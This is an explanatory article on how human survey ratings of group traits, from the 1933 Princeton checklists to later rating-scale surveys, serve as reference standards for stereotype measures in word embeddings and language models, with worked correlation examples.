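# Human survey ratings of group traits as ground truth for stereotype measures in language models

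## How a survey becomes a reference for a stereotype measure

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to go together. Because people wrote that text, the model also picks up what they write about groups such as women, pensioners, Muslims or bankers, including stereotypes. Over the past ten years, researchers have built measures of how strongly a given model links a given group with a given trait. To check whether the scores mean anything, many of them turn to social psychology, where researchers have used questionnaires about groups since 1933. They ask dozens or hundreds of respondents how warm, powerful or intelligent the members of a group are, average the answers, and see whether the model's scores line up with the averages. The averages then serve as the reference standard against which researchers judge the measure. Many papers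 call this standard "ground truth" or "gold standard", but both names slightly overstate its status, since a survey of this kind records opinion.

In *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) define stereotypes as recurrent, socially constructed associations that assign fixed characteristics to people because of their group. They distinguish stereotypes from prejudice, which is a feeling about a group, and from discrimination, which is action toward its members. Someone can believe that old people are kind and forgetful without disliking them or treating them badly.

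Researchers measure a stereotype by assigning a number to one group and one trait. In human surveys, this number is the perceived trait rating, a respondent's answer, on a scale, to how well the trait describes people in the group. In language models, it is the group–trait association. Neither number depends on whether the group really has the trait. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) acknowledge a limitation of this approach in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*. General adjectives such as "repellent" can be applied to many groups but miss specific stereotypes such as the angry Black woman.

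### Getting a number out of a model

The oldest method in use relies on word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically 300 or more, that represents a word as a position in a space with that many dimensions. An algorithm sets the positions from the contexts in which words occur. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) give the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which are close together if both appear near "work" or "job", even if no text mentions them together. To measure associations with gender, the researchers subtract the numbers for "woman" from those for "man", do the same for similar pairs such as "he" and "she", and average the differences to get a direction from feminine to masculine. Any other word's score is the cosine of the angle between its position and that direction, a number from −1 to 1. In their illustration, softball and tennis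 fall on the feminine side, boxing and hockey on the masculine side, and soccer near the middle. The same method gives a group–trait association when the sports are replaced with names of groups, and "man" and "woman" with "powerful" and "powerless".

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by filling in hidden words. Researchers can therefore give it a sentence with a gap, "[Group] are ___.", and read off the probability it assigns to a trait word in that gap. The raw probability is a poor score, because common adjectives get a high one whatever the group. Cao and colleagues describe a standard correction, which divides by the probability of the same word when the group is hidden too:

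association = log [ P(trait | "group are ___.") / P(trait | "___ are ___.") ]

Suppose "smart" has a probability of 0.02 after a group's name and 0.01 when the name is hidden. The ratio is 2 and the association is 0.69. For a group where the probability is 0.005, the association is −0.69. Cao and colleagues then subtract the score for "powerless" from the score for "powerful" to place each group on a scale between the two words. They also tried an alternative that measures how much the last layer would have to change before the trait became the model's top guess for the gap.

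Researchers can put the survey question directly to a chat model. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, did this in August 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2 model, prompting for a rating from 1 to 5 and for reasons. Because a chat model's output is partly random and varies with small changes in wording, they used two versions of the prompt, ran the rating question ten times for each pairing of group and trait word, and averaged the ratings. In pilot runs Gemini refused about a third of the prompts, and the researchers switched off the safety settings for the main experiments. The refusals illustrate that a chat model's rating reflects both the text it learned from and how its developers trained it to talk about groups.

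### Why the number needs an outside check

An embedding score of 0.2 has no meaning by itself, and a different method could easily have produced another score. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, break an embedding measure into three steps: choosing the text and the algorithm, choosing the words that define the two ends of a scale, and choosing how to compute a position on that scale. Researchers still disagree about how much each choice matters. Masked models require further choices, such as whether the template is a statement, a question ("Why are [group] ___?") or a claim about what people believe. A few options at each step produce dozens of possible measures, and the model alone provides no way to tell which is right.

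Comparing a measure with survey ratings can also reveal unexpected failures. Joseph and Morgan cite earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who found that embedding scores correlated with survey ratings at 0.65 for beliefs about gender but only 0.15 for beliefs about ethnicity.

Two possible checks on a stereotype measure need no survey respondents, but each misses something that ratings capture. The first is internal consistency. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) pairs traits with their opposites, such as intelligence and stupidity, and tests whether a model's scores on one go down as its scores on the other go up. This check is useful because a measure that fails it is probably noise, but a model could pass and still put the groups in an order that no human would recognise. The second check uses sentences that people have already labelled. In CrowS-Pairs,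 a widely used collection, crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) points out that the "anti-stereotypical" sentence of one pair is sometimes more stereotypical than the "stereotypical" sentence of another. The labels miss this because they have only two values, whereas ratings can record degrees.

The survey is useful as a reference because its ratings are graded and do not depend on the model, and because researchers can extend it to any group. It is less clear how much a measure's agreement with the survey proves.

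### Which traits to ask about

Most of the surveys in this literature take their traits from the stereotype content model or a successor to it. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed that stereotypes vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is the perceived good or bad intention of a group, and competence is its perceived ability to act on that intention. In *Stereotype content model across cultures*, Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues (2009) argued that these dimensions matter because people want to know whether strangers mean them harm and whether they are capable of it. A group can be high on one dimension and low on the other, and the model's main claim is that this is common. American respondents rate elderly people as warm but not very competent, rich people as competent but cold, poor people as low on both, and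 the middle class as high on both. According to the model, groups with high status also get high competence ratings, and groups that seem to compete with one's own get low warmth ratings. Cao and colleagues used the later agency–beliefs–communion model, which has two similar dimensions and adds a third, running from conservative to progressive.

Researchers sometimes look for this mixed pattern in a model's answers without human ratings to compare them with. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) reports warmth and competence scores from six chat models for 34 regional identities. In every model, regions with higher warmth scores tended to have lower competence scores, with correlations from −0.16 to −0.56. One would expect the same general pattern from human stereotypes. Only human ratings of the same 34 regions could show whether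 the models give each region the combination of warmth and competence that people do.

### How to ask

Four question formats recur, and they yield different kinds of number.

The trait checklist dates from 1933, when Katz and Braly gave it to students at Princeton. Respondents pick the adjectives that fit a group from a list, and researchers rank the adjectives for that group by how many people picked each. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) takes the five adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans in each Princeton study and checks how high they stand in a language model's own ranking. Low ranks in the survey are hard to interpret, since respondents may leave an adjective unticked because they think it is false of the group or merely because others came to mind sooner.

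On an agreement scale, respondents rate how well each trait describes a group. Fiske and colleagues asked "As viewed by society, how competent are members of this group?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They repeated the question for confident, independent, competitive and intelligent, and averaged the five ratings into a competence score. The warmth score averaged the ratings for tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere. They then averaged each score over respondents for each of 23 groups. All nine traits are positive because the researchers had tried negative ones in earlier work and found that respondents did not use them consistently across groups. A low warmth score therefore means "not warm", which is perhaps milder than "cold".

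The semantic differential is a rating scale with a word at each end. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed it in the 1950s to measure the meaning of any concept. *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence)* (Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt, 2013) applied it to groups, with seven points between pairs such as warm and cold or strong and weak. Cao and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 100 between powerless and powerful. This type of scale is the closest human counterpart to the line that researchers draw through a word embedding. Its midpoint is ambiguous, because a respondent who puts a group at 50 may think it is neither powerful nor powerless, may think some members are powerful and others powerless, or may not know.

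In the estimated-percentage format, respondents guess what percentage of people with a given identity belong to a particular group. Joseph and Morgan asked, "Of all bullies, what percentage of them do you think are…", and provided a slider for each of five ethnic and racial categories. Researchers could compare the guesses for some identities, such as doctors, with official statistics, but they can't do this for ratings of warmth.

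In any of these formats, a survey can give a personal instruction, which asks for respondents' own view of a group, or a societal instruction, which asks how society sees it. Fiske and colleagues used a societal instruction and told respondents that they were "not interested in your personal beliefs". They did so because people are less tempted to make themselves look good when reporting the views of others, and because they wanted to measure the shared stereotype. The population that stands for "society" varies between studies. In Europe, Cuddy and colleagues asked how citizens of the European Community see each of 15 countries, while Kervyn and colleagues asked how most Americans see a group.

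Kozlowski and colleagues asked "how would you rate a steak?" on a scale from very feminine to very masculine, without mentioning any society's view. Joseph and Morgan also asked respondents what they themselves think. Yet both teams treat the averages as a picture of American culture. Joseph and Morgan defend this with evidence that people agree on the great majority of such beliefs, though they concede that there are many counterexamples. The inference is weakest when a stereotype is well known and widely rejected, because asking people for their own views should then give different averages for the same group than asking them for their society's views.

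The same choice arises when researchers prompt language models. Ostrow and Lopez kept the societal wording in their prompts, so a chat model, like the human respondents, is told that the researcher has no interest in its personal beliefs. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) instead had models answer as a member or a non-member of the group that speaks Straattaal, a variety of Dutch.

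### Lining up the two sets of scores

The last step is to compare the human ratings with the model's scores, usually with a correlation coefficient. In the invented example below, five groups have human ratings of power on a scale from 0 to 100 and association scores from a model.

| Group | Human mean | Model score | Model score halved | Halved, plus 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
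| B | 70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| C | 55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| D | 40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| E | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points come to a straight line. Each group has two differences, its human rating minus the human average (55) and its model score minus the model average (0.42). Multiplying the two differences for each group and adding up the products gives 22. The coefficient is this sum divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(1700 × 0.388), or about 25.7, which gives 0.86.

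Spearman's rho uses only the rank order of the groups. The human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model's are 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, so four groups are one place off. Rho equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a group's two ranks and n is the number of groups. Here it is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares the human and model rankings one pair of groups at a time. Five groups make ten pairs. The rankings agree on which group is higher in eight pairs and disagree in two (B and C, D and E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

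All three coefficients run from −1 to 1, but their values aren't directly comparable. The same data here give a tau of 0.6 and a rho of 0.8, so a tau of 0.6 in one paper doesn't necessarily mean worse agreement than a rho of 0.8 in another. Outliers also affect them differently. If group A's model score were 5 instead of 0.9, Pearson would drop to 0.72 and the other two wouldn't change. With only five groups, a tau of 0.6 could also arise by chance, since 14 of the 120 possible orderings of the model's scores give a tau at least that high.

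Neither halving every model score nor adding 0.45 to every score changes any of the coefficients. The order of the groups stays the same, and Pearson's formula subtracts the average and divides by the spread, which cancels both changes. The original model and the model in the last column are therefore equally good on correlation alone, but they differ if their scores are read as ratings from 0 to 1. Humans put two groups below the midpoint, the original model puts three there, and the model in the last column puts none. The original model also puts A far above the rest and D almost at the bottom of the scale.

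Ostrow and Lopez had 97 people rate seven groups, and the average ratings fell between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. The chat models' averages fell between 3 and 4. The models rated the groups higher overall and distinguished less between them, yet the rank correlation with the human ratings was strong for competence and moderate for warmth. These results are enough for a researcher who wants to know which groups a model places lower than others, but the correlation doesn't measure how harshly the model rates them. Subtracting the human rating from the model's would measure this, but only if both are on the same scale. Chat models can answer on the respondents' scale, but cosines and log probabilities have no such scale, which is one reason correlation became the default.

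## Trait checklists from 1933 to 2012 as dated references

The oldest human data in this literature come from checklists, which have no rating scale. In 1932 Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly had Princeton students pick adjectives for ten groups, and other psychologists repeated the exercise at the same university three times over the next 75 years. Few surveys of stereotypes form a series like this, which lets researchers test which generation of respondents a language model most resembles. But the four rounds differ in more than their dates, which complicates the comparison.

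### The Princeton studies

Psychologists call the first three studies the Princeton Trilogy: Katz and Braly (1933), Gilbert (1951), and Karlins, Coffman and Walters (1969). *Stereotyping by Omission* (Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, 2012) added a fourth round. Students filled in the forms in 1932, 1950 and 1967 for the first three studies, and in 2000 and 2007 for the fourth. The data published in 2012 were therefore already five or twelve years old.

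The four samples had 100, 333, 150 and 135 students. The first three were all male and mostly White, while the last had 79 women and 56 men, about a third of them non-White. This difference could have changed the stereotypes, so Bergsieker and colleagues reran their analysis with only the 42 White men and found the same trends.

Each student received a list of 84 adjectives and the names of ten ethnic or national groups: Americans, English, Irish, Italians, Germans, Jews, Chinese, Japanese, Turks and African Americans (called "Negroes" on the older forms). For each group, the student ticked the adjectives that seemed typical and then marked the five most typical. An adjective's score for a group is the percentage of students who put it among their five.

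Students could pick only five adjectives per group, so a group they saw as very efficient and a little cold might get five words about efficiency and none about coldness. Rating scales avoid this problem because each trait is rated separately. To check how much the limit matters, Bergsieker and colleagues showed 258 new students the most popular adjectives for each group, without its name, and asked how warm and competent such a group sounded. Another 165 students rated the named groups on ordinary scales. Across the nine groups other than Americans, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95 for warmth and 0.94 for competence, so the checklist loses little information on these two dimensions, at least.

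The published results also leave out data. Gilbert reported only the top five adjectives for each group, plus any others that at least 20% of the students had picked. Only the last of the four studies published figures for every adjective, so for the earlier years researchers have just a short list of the most-picked adjectives and can't compute a rank correlation over all 84 words.

To measure how flattering the lists were, Karlins and colleagues had people rate each adjective from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). A group's favourability score is the average rating of its most popular adjectives, weighted by how many students picked each one. If 40% of students pick an adjective rated 1.5 and 20% pick one rated −1.5, the score is (0.4 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.6 = 0.5. Bergsieker and colleagues calculated these scores for all four rounds, and six of the ten groups show the range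 of results.

| Group | 1932 | 1950 | 1967 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | −0.76 | −0.38 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Turks | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.66 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.69 | −0.13 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| English | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Americans | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.47 | −0.26 |

The stereotypes of non-European groups became much more favorable, those of the English hardly changed, and the students' opinion of their own nation fell sharply. The score for the Japanese dropped below zero shortly after the Second World War, but by 1967 it was higher than before the war.

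### What were the students reporting?

The change in the first row of the table may not simply reflect a decline in prejudice. In the first three rounds, the competence words in the African American stereotype had an average favourability of −1.27, −1.23 and −1.12. In the last round, no competence word, good or bad, was popular enough to count. The students had stopped picking words like "ignorant" but had not started picking "intelligent". Bergsieker and colleagues found the same for Turks, the other group with a negative competence score in 1932, and a similar shift toward neutral for groups that students had once described as cold. They call this "stereotyping by omission".

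They also ran experiments on why people omit things. Participants read about a fellow student, Pat, who was, for instance, kind but made unintelligent comments, and then described Pat for themselves, a friend or casual acquaintances. The more public the audience, the more they left out Pat's negative trait, and concern about the impression they would make explained the effect. The experiments tested descriptions of an individual, not of ethnic groups, and the researchers accept that a real fall in prejudice could also remove negative words from the lists. But the results make it hard to tell whether a word left the top five because students no longer believe it or because they no longer like to be seen picking it.

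Social pressure can make reported stereotypes harsher as well as kinder. Bergsieker and colleagues cite a 1935 study in which Katz and Braly found that students gave more favourable stereotypes in private than in public, at a time when speaking well of a despised group could lower a person's status. The 1933 list may therefore be harsher than what students privately thought, while the 2012 list may be kinder.

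Patricia Devine and Andrew Elliot objected in 1995 that the checklist question was ambiguous, a different problem. It asks for adjectives that seem typical of a group, and a student could answer with either their own beliefs about the group or its reputation. Devine (1989) had argued that stereotypes and personal beliefs are separate, so someone can know what people say about a group without accepting it as true. Devine and Elliot also complained that the Princeton researchers had not measured how prejudiced their respondents were, and that the list of adjectives was out of date.

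Devine and Elliot then corrected these faults and surveyed students at the University of Wisconsin. The students knew a consistent, negative stereotype of Black people, and those high and low in prejudice knew it equally well. Devine and Elliot concluded that the Princeton studies had measured personal beliefs, although most readers took them as a record of the stereotype. If so, the Trilogy documents a decline in personal belief, and the stereotype itself may have survived largely intact.

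Whether a checklist records the stereotypes people know or the beliefs they admit to matters to anyone who uses it as a reference standard for a language model. A model learns from what people write, which includes stereotypes that the writers report, mock or argue against as well as ones they hold. It therefore probably picks up the stereotypes people know at least as readily as the beliefs they admit to. If so, a checklist of admitted beliefs may be the wrong standard, whatever its date.

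### Word embeddings and historic surveys

Garg and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison between word embeddings and historic trait surveys. Joseph and Morgan noted a gap in the results, 0.65 for gender against 0.15 for ethnicity, which would suggest that embeddings are a decent measure of gender stereotypes and a nearly useless measure of ethnic ones.

Such a gap could have several causes, only some of which are faults of the embeddings, and a researcher can't tell from a low correlation which one is responsible. Gender has two large categories with very common words, such as "he" and "she", so an algorithm has plenty of text from which to learn the difference. Names of ethnic groups are much rarer and often have other meanings ("Turkish" goes with coffee, "English" with grammar). The survey data are weaker too. Where a survey published only its most popular adjectives, the researcher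 has few numbers to correlate. The Princeton results also show that stereotypes of some ethnic groups can change sharply within twenty years, so the text and the survey have to be quite close in date.

The age of these checklists is an advantage when studying historical text. For an embedding trained only on books from the 1950s, a survey from 1950 is a better reference than one from today, and nobody can now collect better data from that period.

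### Language models and speakers of African American English

The second comparison comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, in which Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked which year's list came closest to the associations of models trained on recent text. The article, published in *Nature*, is the final version of *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

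The researchers wanted to measure associations with Black Americans without mentioning race. They borrowed from an old technique in linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In their version, a model reads a tweet in African American English, a dialect with features such as "finna" for the immediate future, and the same tweet in standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The tweet goes into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and the researchers record the probability of each adjective as the next word. An adjective's association with the dialect is

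association = average over tweet pairs of log [ P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English) ]

This is the same kind of log ratio as the correction for masked models, with the standard English tweet in place of the hidden group name. The researchers used 2,019 tweet pairs and nine wordings of the sentence. They also ran the test on 2,000 tweets from the two dialects that weren't translations of each other, since people who speak differently also tend to talk about different things. They call the results covert stereotypes. To measure overt stereotypes, they replaced the tweets with "Black" and "White", as in "The black person is".

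They could not use the whole checklist. The method needs adjectives that every model treats as a single unit of text, and only 37 of the 84 qualified. "Quick-tempered", "sly" and "pleasure-loving", for example, were lost. The "top five" for each year are therefore the five most popular of the surviving adjectives:

- 1933: lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid
- 1951: musical, lazy, ignorant, religious, stupid
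- 1969: musical, lazy, sensitive, ignorant, religious
- 2012: loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive

Hofmann and colleagues measured agreement by how near the top of a model's ranking these five words stood. Their measure builds on average precision, a score used to evaluate search engines. They located each word from the human list in the model's ranking, calculated what fraction of the adjectives up to and including that word were on the human list, and averaged these fractions. GPT2's covert ranking, for example, began with dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy. If the human list contains only the first word for 1933, "lazy", the score is 1/5 because that word is in fifth place. If it contains the first two, "lazy" and "ignorant", the fractions are 1/4 for "ignorant" and 2/5 for "lazy", which average 0.325. They calculated this score for the first word, the first two, and so on up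 to all five, and averaged the five results. A perfect match scores 1. Random orderings of the 37 adjectives scored 0.162 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

The preprint gives the average agreement for four of the five models. It omits GPT4 because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable next words.

| Model | Stereotype | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
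| GPT2 | covert | 0.324 | 0.300 | 0.251 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa | covert | 0.329 | 0.268 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| T5 | covert | 0.376 | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.191 |
| GPT3.5 | covert | 0.466 | 0.297 | 0.272 | 0.230 |
| GPT2 | overt | 0.193 | 0.209 | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| RoBERTa | overt | 0.131 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 0.409 |
| T5 | overt | 0.135 | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.160 |
| GPT3.5 | overt | 0.118 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.233 |

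The covert stereotypes in all four models agree best with the 1933 round, and the agreement falls with every later round. By 2012, agreement is no longer significantly above chance for any model. Hofmann and colleagues report the opposite trend for the overt stereotypes, which agree best with the 2012 round.

The overt trend is much weaker than the covert one. Only two of the sixteen overt scores are significantly above chance, and both are from RoBERTa. Without RoBERTa, the averages show no trend (0.197 for 1951, 0.205 for 1969 and 0.194 for 2012). The overt results do show that the models did not reproduce the 1933 list when the prompt named the group.

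Overt and covert stereotypes differ more clearly in favourability, which the researchers computed from each model's top five adjectives, weighted by association. For GPT3.5 it was 1.05 for the overt stereotypes and −1.03 for the covert ones, on the same scale from −2 to 2. GPT4's overt adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant, while its covert ones were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. In all five models the covert adjectives were less favourable than the human list of 1933. This is the basis for the claim that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in an experiment.

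Part of the gap comes from how developers train chat models. GPT3.5 is a version of GPT3 with added training on human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the developers adjust it accordingly. Overt favourability rose from 0.22 in GPT3 to 1.05 in GPT3.5, while covert favourability went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within the noise. A chat model's overt associations may therefore reflect its developers' sense of what is acceptable in the 2020s more than any stereotype in its training text, so there is little reason to expect them to closely match what students believed in any year.

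### Does the best-fitting year date the model?

Hofmann and colleagues call the covert stereotypes "archaic" and date them to before the civil rights movement. The trend in the table is consistent and held across nearly all of the prompts. But there are reasons to doubt that the measure distinguishes one decade from another.

The 1933 and 1951 lists contain the same five words and differ only in that "musical" moves from third to first. But GPT3.5's agreement falls from 0.466 to 0.297, because the measure gives the first word on the human list the most weight. "Lazy" led GPT3.5's overall covert ranking, which scores a full point in the first of the measure's five steps if the human list also starts with "lazy", and at most a sixth of a point if it starts with "musical". The drop therefore reflects where Princeton men ranked one flattering adjective.

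The human lists become more favourable with every round, so a model that simply ranked the most insulting adjectives first would probably also fit 1933 best, since that list opens with two insults. The covert rankings look somewhat like this. Across the 37 adjectives, the rank correlation between a word's favourability and its association with the dialect in the models was −0.637. In the 2012 survey, the correlation between favourability and the students' choices was 0.115, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students chose a mix of favourable and unfavourable words, while the models attached unfavourable words to the dialect fairly indiscriminately. Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and artificially garbled tweets to test whether the models respond negatively in the same way to any dialect or irregular text, and found that this could not explain the results. That makes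 a good case that the hostility is specific to African American English, but it doesn't show that the hostility comes from the 1930s.

A better test of which round a model's stereotypes match would use words that are about equally unkind but come from different rounds, though the data contain few of these. "Lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid" are on the 1933 list but not the 2012 one, and "loud" and "aggressive" are on the 2012 list but not the 1933 one. GPT2, RoBERTa and T5 have all three of the old words in their covert top five and neither of the new ones. GPT3.5 has one of each. GPT4, the newest model in the study, which the agreement analysis had to leave out, has both of the new words and only "ignorant" from the old ones. Five words per model is very little evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the later models reflect the stereotypes of 1933 more than those of 2012.

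Devine and Elliot's result suggests another explanation for the models' agreement with the 1933 list. When they asked students directly what the stereotype of Black people was, the answer in 1995 was still negative. If the Princeton lists became kinder because students stopped believing the stereotype, or stopped admitting to it, then the models may have learned a stereotype that people in the 2020s still know and pass on. Hofmann and colleagues lean toward a similar view when they compare the models to a society in which people reject racism in surveys but continue to practise it in subtler ways. On that reading, the models match the 1933 list more because students then stated the stereotype openly than because the models' associations date from that period.

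Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, also point out that the models in this study received different input from the original respondents. The students saw a group's name and picked the traits typical of it, whereas the models saw tweets and their scores measure a contrast with standard English. A trait that a model links equally strongly to both dialects therefore scores zero, however typical it may be. The overt test is closer to the original task, but it is the one that gave almost no agreement.

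None of this affects the main finding, which doesn't rely on human ratings. The models chose more negative adjectives and made less favorable decisions about a tweet's writer when the same tweet was in African American English rather than standard English. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English.

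All of these models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the checklist comparison on their successors. The nearest evidence is about spelling, a milder kind of variation. Nguyen and Rosseel gave people and newer chat models identical pairs of tweets that differ in one word, such as "nvr" and "never". Both rated how formal the tweet was and how careful its writer was, from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's, and more so when the prompt stayed close to the instructions for humans, although the models spread their answers differently over the scale. The newer models evidently form impressions of a writer from spelling much as people do. Because these results concern spelling rather than race, they don't show whether the covert stereotypes of 2023 have faded, or which year would fit best now.

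### How reference data age

Hofmann and colleagues describe the 2012 list as "current human stereotypes", but it was based on answers from 135 students at one university, collected 17 to 24 years before their article appeared. If the stereotypes in 2024 chat models differed from that list, either the models or the list could have been wrong about present-day opinion.

The lists become outdated faster for some groups than for others. Bergsieker and colleagues measured how far the ten most popular adjectives for each group in 2000–2007 overlapped with those of earlier rounds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for an overlap no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.51 for European groups and 0.32 for the others. For African Americans and Turks the overlap with earlier rounds was not significant, and for the Japanese kappa was −0.09 between 1950 and the 2000s. An old survey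 may still be usable for the English, but it is least reliable for the groups of most interest to people who study bias in language models.

A fixed word list also limits respondents to confirming or dropping traits that the psychologists of 1932 thought to include, so they cannot report a stereotype that has arisen since. The results may therefore show an old stereotype fading but miss a new one that has replaced it. This limitation matters less if the aim is to follow one particular stereotype. Hofmann and colleagues also did this, by subtracting a model's average association for all other adjectives from its average for the 1933 adjectives. In larger models, the difference was greater on the covert test and smaller on the overt test. This difference measures how much of a specified old stereotype a model retains, without assuming anything about what people believe today.

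Only a new survey can show what people believe now. Ash, Scott and colleagues (2024) surveyed stereotypes about Black people in *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes*, following Devine and Elliot's advice to ask separately which stereotypes respondents know and which they believe. They found that the content had shifted overall and that answers had become more varied. Greater variation is a problem for any reference of this kind, old or new, because the more respondents differ, the fewer of them a list of the five most popular adjectives represents.

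## Fifty-seven identities rated on seventeen scales

A trait checklist gives researchers only a handful of popular adjectives for each group, too few for a proper correlation. To test word embeddings more thoroughly, two teams ran new surveys in which respondents rated every word on the same sliding scales. The first survey mostly covered everyday things like foods and sports, and the second covered kinds of people.

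### Steaks, sports and first names

Kozlowski and colleagues recruited 398 Americans in 2016 and 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents rated 59 words from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, working class to upper class, and White to African American. Eight of the words were first names, such as Tyrone and Molly, and the rest named occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, music genres and sports. The researchers picked words they expected to differ widely on the scales. Only the eleven occupations are groups of people, though the first names come close.

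Mechanical Turk workers aren't a cross-section of the United States. About half of the sample had a bachelor's degree, compared with 31% in Census data, and only 26 of the 398 respondents (6.5%) were African American, compared with 12.5% of the population. The researchers therefore weighted the answers by sex, education and race, so that people from under-represented categories counted for more. If they had weighted by race alone, each African American respondent would have counted as about 1.9 people. They didn't weight by age, although the average respondent was 34 and the average person in the Census data was 47.

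These are the correlations between the weighted averages and the scores from three embeddings:

| Text behind the embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams (books, 2000–2012) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The article describes the unweighted results as substantively similar but doesn't print the correlations. The accompanying data files, *Geometry of Culture*, contain weighted and unweighted versions of all 177 averages, and weighting changes none of them by more than 2.5 points out of 100. The largest change is in the class rating of boxing, from 34.5 to 36.9. Since the averages run from about 10 to 90, changes this small can hardly affect a correlation.

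This doesn't prove that different kinds of respondents agree. Weighting raises African Americans' share of the average from 6.5% to 12.5%, so even if they rated a word 20 points differently from everyone else, its average would move by only 1.2 points.

*The Geometry of Culture & Society*, a set of lecture slides by team member Evans (2023), gives a quite different pair of "weighted" and "unweighted" correlations. For Google News, weighting raises the correlation from 0.869 to 0.928 for gender, from 0.520 to 0.649 for class and from 0.699 to 0.813 for race. These weights almost certainly apply to word pairs, not respondents. Normally every pair, such as "rich" and "poor", counts equally toward the direction in the embedding, but the researchers could instead weight each pair to best fit the survey. In their 2018 preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues note that this "necessarily improves" the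 correlation. The higher figures are therefore weak evidence about the embedding, because the same 59 averages would be used both to choose the weights and to test the result.

The choice of pairs matters even without fitted weights. Between the preprint and the article, the team expanded the class list from eight pairs to about forty, and the correlation for the Common Crawl embedding rose from 0.40 to 0.57 on the same survey. With a single pair, the correlation for class averaged about 0.2 in the embedding trained on books. Changing how the words were paired, such as matching "rich" with "impoverished" instead of "poor", made little difference. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a way to measure how reliable a list of word pairs is.

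The embedding's accuracy also differs widely between kinds of words, which a single correlation doesn't show. Kozlowski and colleagues took all pairs of words within a category whose average ratings differed significantly, and checked whether the Google News embedding put them in the same order. On the race scale, it ordered 94.7% of the pairs of first names correctly but only 51.5% of the pairs of occupations, which is close to chance. Respondents had placed all the occupations between 33 and 51, while the first names ranged from 21 to 87. The correlation of 0.75 for race is therefore a poor guide to how well the embedding matches ratings of occupations, the only groups of people in the survey. On the gender scale, where occupations differ much more, the embedding ordered 93.6% of the pairs correctly.

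### Why widely spread ratings give high correlations

The team found a similar pattern in an older survey. In 1958 the psychologists Jenkins, Russell and Suci published 30 college students' ratings of 360 common words on 20 scales, such as hard–soft and good–bad. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the ratings of 349 of these words with an embedding trained on books from the 1950s. All 20 correlations were positive and significant, and six were above 0.60, including those for kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. The correlations were generally lower on scales where the average rating varied little from word to word. On rounded–angular, for example, most words averaged near the middle.

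There is a simple arithmetic reason to expect this. Suppose that each model score equals the human average plus a random error. If V is the variance of the human averages across the words and E is the variance of the errors, then

correlation = √( V / (V + E) )

The correlation is 0.89 when V is four times E and 0.45 when V is a quarter of E. The errors can be equally large in both cases, with only the spread of the words differing. A high correlation may therefore mean that the measure is good or that the words were easy to tell apart. Noise in the human averages also lowers the correlation more when the spread is small.

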